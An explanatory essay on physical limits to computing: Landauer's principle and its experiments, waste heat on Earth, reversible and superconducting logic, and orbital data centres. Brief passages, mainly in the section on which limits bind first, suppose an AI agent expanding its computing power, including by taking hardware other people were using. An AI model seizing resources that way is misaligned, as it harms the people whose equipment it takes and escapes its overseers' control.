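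*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the earlier result as a test of partial erasure. Its own experiment replaced the two laser spots with a feedback system, in which a camera tracks a particle and a computer applies electric forces that imitate any arrangement of wells and barriers the experimenters choose. The result also agreed with Landauer's prediction. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested a nanomagnet, which is much closer to real computer memory than a bead in water, and measured 4.2 zeptojoules, 44 percent above the limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) lists a further confirmation with a single atom.

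Real devices in these experiments get close to the limit, so it is hard to dismiss as a theoretical curiosity. Physicists still have to rely on the second law of thermodynamics to rule out a device that would go below the limit, because the experiments can't.

### What the limit does not cover

The Landauer limit applies only to information that a computer erases. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* reports an experiment in which physicists moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing anything, and released much less heat than kT ln 2. Reversible computation is designed to save energy in this way. Erasing a predictable bit also releases less heat. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the minimum heat from erasing it is 47 percent of the limit.

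The limit assumes the machine has as much time as it needs. In 2020 Karel Proesmans and colleagues showed that erasing a bit in a finite time takes extra work, which doubles when the available time halves. A chip that overwrites its bits billions of times a second therefore has to release more than kT ln 2 of heat per bit, and how much more depends on the device.

Refrigerating the chip doesn't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit on Earth. Gurses (2026) points out in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* that this minimum depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. A refrigerator has to pump heat from the cold chip up to the temperature of its surroundings, and even an ideal one uses enough work to bring the total energy per bit back to kT ln 2 at that higher temperature. Moving the data centre from a 300-kelvin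 climate to an Antarctic one at 220 kelvin would reduce the minimum by about a quarter.

### How far present machines are from the limit

Gurses, an engineer at MIT and Caltech, proposes ranking civilizations by the number of operations they can perform per second:

Ω = P/ε

Here P is power in watts, ε is the energy per operation in joules, and Ω is the number of operations per second. An operation puts a physical system with two possible states into a specified one, whatever state it was in before. Overwriting a bit and placing an atom both count. The formula leaves out the number of machines and their speed because a thousand slow chips and one fast chip perform the same number of operations per second if they draw the same total power and use the same energy per operation.

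Gurses sets ε at 0.65 femtojoules (0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), the chip industry's figure for the energy a high-performance logic gate used each time it switched in 2023. That is about 230,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, or 5.4 orders of magnitude above it. Published figures for a single switching event range from about four orders of magnitude above the limit for a bare transistor to about six for a practical circuit with its wiring. The 2023 gate is 5.7 orders above the limit if we count the fuel burnt to generate the electricity.

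Data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. If all of this power went to one kind of operation, the formula would give the following rates.

| Operation | Joules per operation | Multiple of the limit | Operations per second from 55 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of result | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 90 million | 2 × 10²³ |
| Logic gate, 2023 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 230,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
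| Bare transistor | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 | 1.9 × 10³¹ |

At the limit, the operations that today's gates could perform with 55 gigawatts would need only about 240 kilowatts. That is the electricity used by about 240 households, since the International Energy Agency (IEA) equates 100 megawatts with the consumption of 100,000 households. In reality, data centres also use power for memory, networks and cooling. El Capitan as a whole, for example, uses as much energy for each bit of its results as 400 gates use to switch once.

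Gurses calculates that the energy of a switching event has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, about five of them from making devices smaller. The number of computations per joule used to double about every 1.6 years, but since 2000 it has doubled only about every 2.6 years. At the slower rate, closing a gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude would take another 46 years. The industry's roadmap projects much slower progress for the gate itself, with its energy only halving between 2023 and 2033, to 0.33 femtojoules.

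Living cells suggest that much more efficient machines are possible at room temperature. A ribosome, which assembles proteins, uses only about 32 times the Landauer limit for each bit it specifies. The comparison isn't exact, because copying a template doesn't have to erase information, but it shows that reliable molecular machinery can work with thousands of times less energy than a logic gate.

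### How much room is left for improvement

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further AI could improve if people put no obstacles in its way. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts both the amount of computing and how well the software uses it. The estimate is about 23 orders of magnitude, with 12 from software, 6 from chips and 5 from energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says progress could slow long before reaching these limits.

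The chip estimate starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that a floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication, has to erase about 10 bits. It takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level of about 10¹³. The current type of chip seems able to improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

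Ten erasures per FLOP is too few for ordinary circuits. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 300 gates, and each gate overwrites its previous output. Reaching 10 erasures would require a nearly fully reversible design. At 300 erasures, the ceiling drops to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. Forethought's starting point also looks high. Gurses describes an AI server that draws up to 10.2 kilowatts for about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which is only 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. With both corrections, the gap is again about six orders of magnitude, so the estimate still holds, partly because the two corrections happen to offset each other.

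Forethought assumes that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy capture by 3,000, so the energy available to AI chips could grow by a factor of 300,000. The second assumption is very demanding, because humanity's energy supply averages 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, and 3,000 times that is nearly half of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Even if the multiplier applies only to electricity, panels that convert a quarter of the light would have to cover about a third of the planet, which is more than all its land.

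The software estimate is the weakest, and it makes up more than half of the total. It starts by assuming that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought expected OpenAI to train GPT-6, then a future model, with 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10 orders, which gives a range of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

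This result depends on how wasteful one expects the training run to be. If GPT-6 took 10²⁷ FLOP, the same method would leave 10 orders of magnitude of room for improvement instead of 12, even though the best possible software would be the same. The comparison with a human lifetime also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before learning began. The further 4 to 10 orders are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, whereas the limit for chips rests on physical law. Software may have 12 orders of room, but an estimate of 6 or 15 would be about as easy to defend.

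In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA finds that better software and hardware have recently reduced the energy per AI task by at least a factor of ten a year. But people have started using AI for reasoning and for long tasks done by agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query, and total demand has kept rising.

Better software lets a computer do more with each operation, but it doesn't change how many operations a joule can power. For example, a computer searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes 500,000 steps on average if it reads from the top. If it instead checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the name and repeats, it takes about 20. This makes the search 25,000 times as efficient on the same hardware. Of Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude, only the 11 from chips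 and energy would increase the number of operations.

### How much heat the planet can take

Forethought's 300,000-fold increase would raise the power used by AI chips to 1–3 quadrillion watts (a quadrillion is 10¹⁵). The Earth absorbs about 120 quadrillion watts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount back into space. If people release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that as well.

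Take 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight, or 1.2 quadrillion watts, as a threshold. The IEA reports that the electricity use of data centres grew by 17 percent in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate from 55 gigawatts, the time to reach the threshold would be

ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰) / ln(1.17) ≈ 64 years.

At 17 percent growth, data centres would use as much power in 37 years as humanity now uses for everything, so the calculation illustrates exponential growth but is a poor forecast. The date of reaching the threshold depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, consumption grew by 12 percent a year over the five years to 2024, and at that rate the threshold is 88 years away. Starting from the roughly 130 gigawatts of primary energy behind the 55 gigawatts of electricity brings the date forward by only about six years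 at 17 percent growth.

A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so to radiate 1 percent more it has to become about a quarter of a percent hotter. The Earth radiates to space like a body at about 254 kelvin, so the direct effect is a warming of about 0.6 degrees Celsius. Warming also adds water vapour to the air and melts reflective ice, and both cause further warming. Spread over the planet, 1.2 quadrillion watts is about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, for which climate scientists' central estimate is about 3 degrees of warming. Scaling this down to 2.4 watts gives a little under 2 degrees, though heat released at the surface may not act exactly as carbon dioxide does.

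People or machines might accept 2 degrees of warming, but they could not accept much more growth after that. Gurses calculates that a radiator the size of the Earth, shedding both the absorbed sunlight and 10¹⁹ watts of extra heat, would run at 769 kelvin, which is hot enough to melt lead. At 17 percent growth a year, data centres would reach 10¹⁹ watts less than 60 years after crossing the 1 percent threshold. More efficient chips would allow more operations within this limit on heat, but would not raise it. At the Landauer limit, 1.2 quadrillion watts would allow about 4 × 10³⁵ erasures per second, nearly ten orders of magnitude more than today's gates could perform with the power of today's data centres.

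The calculation assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface, as it is with nuclear fission and fusion. Both release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and all of it ends up as heat, including what a power station loses before it makes electricity. Fossil fuels add heat too, but their carbon dioxide is the bigger problem. Sunlight collected in orbit and beamed down would also add heat.

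Solar panels on the ground are different because they power computers mostly with sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They do add some heat if they are darker than the surface they cover. If pale desert sand reflects 35 percent of the light, and a panel reflects 10 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity, each joule of electricity comes with 1.25 joules of extra absorbed sunlight. On a dark surface, the panel adds almost no heat. A nuclear plant that is one-third efficient adds 3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

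An agent that relied on solar power would run short of space instead. To generate 1.2 quadrillion watts, panels with 20 percent efficiency would have to cover about 5 percent of the Earth's surface, roughly the area of North America.

### Which limits bind first

Data centres are still far below these limits. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and about 1.5 percent of world demand. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that this will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would average 114 gigawatts, or about a millionth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

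For now, the obstacles are equipment and permission to connect it. Asianet Newsable names Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland as places where developers plan far more data centres than the local grid can supply at its peak. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by currentclimatedp, gives the IEA's waiting times as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Developers therefore can't easily avoid the grid by building their own power stations. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation but are building only 5.6.

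Heat is already a problem inside data centres. According to the IEA, a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, gives off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers. Designers have to remove that heat before the chips overheat, which they can do by improving the cooling or spacing out the racks. Neither would help if the whole planet were too warm.

An agent that wanted more computing power this decade would have to wait for turbines, transformers and memory chips like everyone else, or take hardware that other people were using. If AI systems and robots learned to make this equipment themselves, the waits could become much shorter. The agent could then increase its power use about 10,000-fold before its waste heat reached the 1 percent threshold, and its efficiency about 100,000-fold before its logic gates reached the Landauer limit.

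## Reversible computers: can computing avoid the energy cost?

A reversible computer, which can undo every step, would avoid the Landauer limit by never erasing anything. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Landauer considered such a machine but gave up on it because it would have to record every operation, and the records would soon fill its memory. Clearing them would then release the heat the machine had avoided producing. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to clear the records without erasing them.

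### Bennett's construction

Bennett's machine runs the calculation forward and records every step. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards. Undoing each step clears its record, so at the end the machine holds the input and the answer, and the memory that held the records is blank again.

For example, a computer might square a two-digit number, keep the last two digits, and do this four times. Starting from 03, the results are 09, 81, 61 and 21. These steps lose information, because 47 and 53 would also have given 09 at the first step. A two-digit number takes 7 bits to store. An ordinary computer can use a single register (a small block of memory) and overwrite it with each new result, which erases 4 × 7 = 28 bits. A reversible computer uses more registers.

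| Stage | Input | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| After running forward | 3 | 9, 81, 61, 21 | 0 |
| After copying the answer | 3 | 9, 81, 61, 21 | 21 |
| After two steps back | 3 | 9, 81, 0, 0 | 21 |
| End | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 21 |

To clear the 21 in the record, the computer squares the 61 next to it, gets 21 again and subtracts it. It then clears the 61 in the same way, using the 81. Subtraction is reversible because adding the same number restores the old value. Each squaring consists of smaller steps, which the computer also records and clears this way.

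The whole calculation erases nothing. If someone later wipes the answer, that erases 7 bits. With a million squarings, the ordinary computer would overwrite 7 million bits and the reversible one would still have only 7 to wipe. (The old and new numbers are related, so in theory the ordinary computer could lose less than this, but ordinary circuits don't use the relation.)

The minimum heat therefore depends on how much data the machine keeps, regardless of how long it runs. A reversible version of Minsky's theorem-proving machine could try any number of proofs, clear the failed ones and keep the one that works. If the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof average 50 characters, they take up about 7 × 10⁹ bits. Erasing that many random bits at room temperature releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, the energy a 2023 logic gate uses to switch 30,000 times.

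### The price in memory and time

Running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, which is tolerable. The memory for the record is a bigger problem, because it grows with the length of the calculation. In 1989 Bennett published a way to use less memory. The machine runs forward for a stretch, saves the result as a checkpoint, and runs backwards to clear the record of that stretch. It then continues from the checkpoint. Later it clears the old checkpoints by repeating the stretches that produced them.

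The machine can also group stretches into longer stretches, and those into still longer ones. With n levels and k stretches at each level, an ordinary calculation of kⁿ steps takes (2k − 1)ⁿ steps to run reversibly and needs n(k − 1) + 1 registers besides the input. For about a million squarings (2²⁰), this gives the following choices.

| Method | Steps | Registers besides the input |
|---|---|---|
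| Ordinary computer | 1.05 million | 1 |
| Full record | 2.1 million | 1.05 million |
| Two levels, k = 1,024 | 4.2 million | 2,047 |
| Four levels, k = 32 | 15.8 million | 125 |
| Twenty levels, k = 2 | 3.5 billion | 21 |

In 2000 Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp proved that a reversible machine can work with hardly more memory than an ordinary one, but its running time can then grow exponentially with the size of the memory.

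The extra steps also add to the energy used, because every step on a real machine loses some energy. The version with 125 registers takes 15 times as many steps as the ordinary computer, so it saves energy only if each of its steps loses less than a fifteenth as much.

### Reversible gates

Computers calculate using logic gates, and most ordinary gates lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that a reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs, with each combination of inputs producing a different combination of outputs. Two well-known examples, named after the computer scientists Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin, have three inputs. The Toffoli gate flips the third bit if the first two are both 1. The Fredkin gate swaps the second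 and third bits if the first is 1.

| Input | Toffoli output | Fredkin output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Every possible output appears exactly once in each column, and applying either gate twice restores the input. If the third input is 0, the third output of both gates is the AND of the first two inputs. If the third input is 1, the third output of the Toffoli gate is the opposite of AND, called NAND. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

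A gate loses less information if it keeps more of its inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, a gate that outputs only the NAND of two bits loses 1.19 bits. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) presents a design for a NAND gate that also keeps one of the inputs. This gate loses half a bit, so its minimum heat is 0.347 kT. The Toffoli gate keeps both inputs and loses no information.

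Quantum gates are reversible because two perfectly distinguishable states of an isolated system stay that way as it evolves, so a gate can never turn both into the same state. Quantum computers also need Bennett's method, because leftover records of intermediate steps would spoil the interference that quantum algorithms depend on. But measuring or resetting a qubit (the quantum version of a bit) is irreversible, and error correction needs a constant supply of freshly reset qubits.

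### What still releases heat

According to Gurses, reversible logic still loses kT ln 2 of energy for each bit erased, as an error or an output, plus an amount that falls as the logic slows down. A logical operation itself has no minimum energy loss.

The loss from speed is easiest to see in a silicon chip, which represents a 1 by charging a small capacitor. Connecting the capacitor suddenly to a supply at voltage V wastes ½CV², where C is its capacitance, regardless of the wires' resistance. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) gives the loss as (RC/t)CV² when the voltage rises gradually over a time t, where R is the resistance of the wires and transistors. The loss is a tenth of that from a sudden connection if t is 20 times RC, and a hundredth if t is 200 times RC. Engineers call this slow switching adiabatic.

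Errors are a problem for slow machines. When noise flips a bit, the machine can't reverse the event because it has no record of what the surrounding atoms did. It can restore the right value by comparing spare copies, but this leaves it with information about where the error was. It has to erase that information to make room for the next error's.

Bennett and colleagues point out that, with these two sources of entropy, one speed produces the least entropy per step. If each step takes time t, friction produces entropy a/t per step, and errors that occur at a constant rate add bt. The total is lowest at t = √(a/b), where the two terms are equal and add up to 2√(ab).

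Suppose friction produces one bit of entropy when a step takes a nanosecond, and proportionally less when the step is slower, while errors add a millionth of a bit per nanosecond. Total entropy is lowest when a step takes 1,000 nanoseconds, at 0.002 bits, 500 times less than the one-nanosecond step. At a million nanoseconds per step, the total is about one bit again, nearly all of it from errors. Making errors 100 times rarer would lower the minimum tenfold, but the step that achieves it would take ten times as long. Bennett and colleagues add that the speed that minimizes entropy is the right one only if stored negentropy is scarcer than hardware. A machine with plenty of energy and few chips should run faster.

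Silicon has a similar optimum even without errors, because transistors leak current. Thornton's full formula includes a leakage loss that grows with t, so slowing the chip past a certain point wastes more energy.

A reversible computer also needs a supply of blank memory. Erasing a terabyte of random data at room temperature releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which is trivial, and Bennett's method returns the working memory blank so that the machine can reuse it. New results still gradually fill the memory. The machine can clear an old answer by recalculating it from its input and subtracting it, but it can't clear a camera image or other outside data this way unless it has another copy. To learn anything lasting, the machine has to use up blank memory, because clearing everything it calculates returns it to its starting state.

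### Superconducting circuits and the cost of cooling

Superconducting circuits, in which current flows without resistance at very low temperatures, have some of the lowest energy losses so far. One design, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, represents a bit by the direction of a current in a tiny loop. A slowly changing clock signal turns one stable state into two and back again, so the bit settles without a sudden drop in energy.

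The circuits run at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, where the Landauer limit is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) reports a loss of about 10⁻²⁰ joules in tests at 5 gigahertz, which is about 250 times that limit. MANA, an experimental microprocessor from 2020, uses devices rated at 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, about 35 times the limit.

These figures leave out the energy used for refrigeration. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, and real ones commonly need several hundred to a thousand. At a thousand, 10⁻²⁰ joules becomes 10⁻¹⁷, which is still 65 times less than the 2023 logic gate uses. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) cites a much larger advantage over silicon, seven orders of magnitude for some algorithms, including refrigeration. *Beyond Moore's technologies*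 describes such a comparison, but with a reconfigurable silicon chip, which uses much more energy than a chip built for one task. Differences in energy loss between individual devices can't explain most of that gap.

Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit to flip. Its claimed energy use is a million times lower than that of today's chips, before counting the energy for cooling. With the same thousandfold cooling penalty, it would use about 3,000 times less energy than the 2023 gate.

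Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, measured losses below the limit. They built a ring of 256 superconducting junctions and sent whirlpools of current around it, each carrying a bit. From the current needed to keep the whirlpools moving, they found that shifting a bit from one junction to the next released less energy than the limit of kT ln 2, at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. The ring can go below the limit because it erases nothing, but it also does no calculation. A second ring, which included devices meant for reversible logic, lost about 16 times the limit per shift, apparently because the whirlpools moved unevenly between its different sections.

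Gates that do calculate are further from their theoretical minimum energy use. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, fast superconducting gates used roughly 10 to 100 times that minimum. One design became faster and more reliable without using more energy by relying on the momentum of the circuit's state, much as a rolling ball can coast over a flat stretch. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) models gates that would reach the Landauer limit if every component were perfect. Realistic manufacturing differences raise the energy loss to seven times the limit. A chip of these gates would also perform about one-thousandth as many operations per second as conventional superconducting logic of the same area.

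### Silicon chips that recycle energy

Reversible logic can save energy in silicon even while silicon logic uses far more energy than the Landauer limit. Thornton explains that an adiabatic chip saves energy by guiding charge back to the power supply, and the charge has a path back only if the circuit undoes the calculation. If a gate erases a bit instead, it loses the whole switching energy, about a million times kT ln 2.

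The London company Vaire Computing has tested reversible computing with a chip called Ice River. Its on-chip power supply raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so energy moves back and forth as in a pendulum. In an August 2025 test, the chip used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

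Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip ran at 500 megahertz and had a recovery factor of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors. The recovery factor is the energy the logic handles divided by the energy it loses. By the formula in Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, these factors correspond to energy savings of 29 and 44 percent. The company had expected 50 percent. Clarke explains in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that this figure came from simulations made before the chip arrived, though a headline in May 2025 attributed it to "initial tests".

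A factor of 1.41 is 0.15 orders of magnitude, while the 2023 gate is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) finds energy savings of up to about fivefold for more modern transistors at lower frequencies, but only in simulation.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic silicon test chips since the 1990s. Many worked, but none led to a commercially useful system. He blames the inductors, the coils that store the energy between cycles and waste some of it. He proposes replacing them with a superconducting layer that stores more energy in the same area. One layer would be enough for a small chip that controls qubits, but a leading AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

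Adiabatic silicon also has drawbacks that better inductors wouldn't remove. Most designs carry each signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and they charge every part of the circuit in every cycle, even where nothing changes. Thornton doubts that such logic will suit general-purpose processors and expects it to be more useful for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, such as the arithmetic in accelerator chips.

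### Trading energy for hardware

Slow operation is less of a drawback when many chips can share the work. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. This figure refers to the power one chip draws, since each operation uses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many per second. Two such chips do the work of the original using half the power.

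More generally, if N machines share a power supply P and the loss per operation is proportional to speed, the total number of operations per second is proportional to √(PN). Four times as many machines on the same power supply can do twice as many operations per second. An agent on Earth that had reached the limit on waste heat could therefore keep increasing its computing power by building more reversible machines and running each one more slowly.

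Running reversible computers more slowly saves energy only until they reach the best speed for their error rate. Below that speed, errors waste more energy than the slower steps save, so each joule again allows only a limited number of operations. That number depends on how rare engineers can make errors. Thermodynamics doesn't fix it in advance, although it does fix the minimum energy for erasing a bit at kT ln 2. Until its machines slow to the best speed, an agent with a fixed supply of energy would still have a use for more matter.

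## Computers in orbit, from one satellite to the whole output of the Sun

An agent that had used up the Earth's capacity for waste heat could put its next computers in space, where their heat wouldn't warm the planet. Several companies already want to put AI data centres in orbit, mainly for the sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) calculates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. An orbiting data centre also needs no grid connection.

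In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites that carry its AI chips. In early 2026 SpaceX applied to US regulators to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. The start-up Starcloud then applied for 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to Forethought. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". Much less hardware is in orbit. By May 2026 China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had run one of Alibaba's language models. The large constellations were still business plans in late November, when *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reported on the engineering problems they face.

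### Losing heat in a vacuum

A thermos flask keeps coffee hot by surrounding it with a vacuum, and a satellite is in much the same position. On the ground, air or water carries a computer's heat away. In orbit there is nothing for the heat to flow into, so the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates a power of

P = εσAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is 1 for a perfectly black surface and lower for any real one. This is the Stefan-Boltzmann law. Because of the fourth power, a surface at 600 kelvin radiates 16 times as much as the same surface at 300 kelvin.

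*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) applies the law to a satellite with radiators at 350 kelvin (77 degrees Celsius) and chips that use one megawatt, enough for about a hundred large AI servers. More realistic assumptions require a larger radiator area.

| Assumption added | Net heat lost per square metre | Radiator area |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly black surface with a clear view of space | 851 W | 1,180 m² |
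| Emissivity of 0.9, with 15 percent of the view blocked | 651 W | 1,540 m² |
| Pumps, power conversion and other equipment add 25 percent more heat | 651 W | 1,920 m² |
| Radiators absorb 150 W/m² from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself | 501 W | 2,500 m² |

Hotter radiators could be smaller. Raising their temperature by a tenth, from 350 kelvin (77°C) to 385 kelvin (112°C), would cut the area by about a third, even without counting the heat they absorb. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter than the radiators, and 77°C is already close to the limit for high-performance chips.

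### A one-megawatt satellite

Turyshev's satellite also needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels, slightly more than an American football field. They have to supply 1.25 megawatts despite losses in conversion and storage and years of radiation damage. The panels weigh 16.9 tonnes and the radiators 12.5. The structure, engines, shielding and other equipment add 5 to 30 tonnes, for a total of 34 to 59.

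SpaceX advertises a capacity of 22 tonnes for its Falcon 9 rocket, so by weight alone the satellite would take two or three launches. Turyshev considers a cluster of 100-kilowatt satellites more practical. Tomaswick estimates that meeting the low end of the expected growth in American data centres would take 170,000 such satellites over five years. With four on each Falcon 9, that is 42,500 launches, or 23 a day. Starship, the much larger rocket SpaceX is developing, could carry about 30 of these 5-tonne satellites, which would reduce this to about three launches a day.

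Data links are another bottleneck. Suppose a satellite has a laser link with a peak rate of 100 gigabits per second. A ground station is in view about a fifth of the time, and tracking and error correction use 30 percent of the capacity. If clouds block a single station half the time, the average falls to 7 gigabits per second. With eight stations it rises to 14, and more stations would hardly help because clouds would rarely block all eight at once.

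Fourteen gigabits per second is about 150 terabytes a day. That is plenty for a long calculation with little input and a short answer, such as the search for a proof, but it would be far too little for a megawatt of computers constantly exchanging data with users and storage on the ground. Forethought adds that links between satellites are also slow, and expects early orbital data centres to run trained AI models rather than train new ones.

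In a later paper, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev adds robots and spare parts. With these, the system would weigh 50 to 75 tonnes per megawatt and need another 5.3 to 9 tonnes of supplies each year. Robots would have to perform about 400 standard tasks per megawatt a year. About 70 of these tasks would deal with breakdowns and worn-out parts. The rest would be planned replacements, because a data centre with five-year-old chips would still work but would struggle to compete.

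### Why the cost estimates differ

Forethought thinks orbital data centres can be cooled, though critics often say that cooling makes them impossible. The radiators on the International Space Station radiate about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, and Forethought expects new ones to radiate 170 to 360. The new radiators would run at 40 degrees Celsius instead of minus 40, which would more than triple the heat they radiate, and carbon fibre would cut their weight to about a sixth. Engineers have demonstrated each improvement separately but have not combined them at this scale.

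A reader found that Forethought's model understated the infrared light that the radiators absorb from the Earth. Correcting this reduces the net cooling of a radiator at 20°C by about 8 percent, from 633 to 585 watts per square metre. A black surface at that temperature emits about 420 watts per square metre from each face, so these figures count both faces of the panel. Turyshev counts one face, and his radiators lose 100 watts per kilogram. This is lower than Forethought's figure mostly because he counts one face and assumes that the panels weigh 5 kilograms per square metre, while Forethought assumes 2.4.

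The two analyses disagree mainly about how much each kilogram will cost, and are much closer on the total weight per kilowatt. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. At 150 tonnes per launch, that is 41 kilograms per kilowatt, within Turyshev's range of 34 to 59.

Turyshev compares the satellite with the buildings, power supply and cooling of a data centre on the ground, which cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre can match this only if building and launching each kilogram costs no more than $250 to $1,000. Launch alone costs $3,360 per kilogram at the Falcon 9's list price.

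Forethought assumes that Starship will make launches much cheaper. It estimates the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, and each estimate includes $25.6 billion for the chips.

| Location | Total cost (billions) | Cost without the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 | $12.0 |
| Ground, solar power with gas backup | $36.8 | $11.2 |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 | $16.9 |
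| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 | $22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 | $9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 | $4.7 |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers. All three cases assume that nobody repairs anything and that 9 percent of the computing power fails each year. The operator then has to launch nearly 40 percent more supporting hardware over five years, because each failed chip leaves its share of the solar panels and radiators unused.

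A launch price of $100 per kilogram would also satisfy Turyshev's test, provided that building the satellite cost no more than $150 to $900 per kilogram. But that price depends on SpaceX reusing both stages of Starship about ten times. By early 2026, SpaceX had flown Starship 11 times and reused one booster, but had never caught or reused the upper stage. Forethought estimates that launch would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw away the whole rocket each time. Google's engineers estimate that launch costs must fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035 for Suncatcher to make sense, according to Scientific American.

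A lighter satellite would help as much as a cheaper rocket. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a design combining solar cells, chips and radiators in each panel. The design weighs 150 tonnes for 16 megawatts, or about 9 kilograms per kilowatt. At that weight, even at Falcon 9 prices, launch would cost about $30,000 per kilowatt. This is within Turyshev's range for infrastructure on the ground, but would leave little money for building the satellite.

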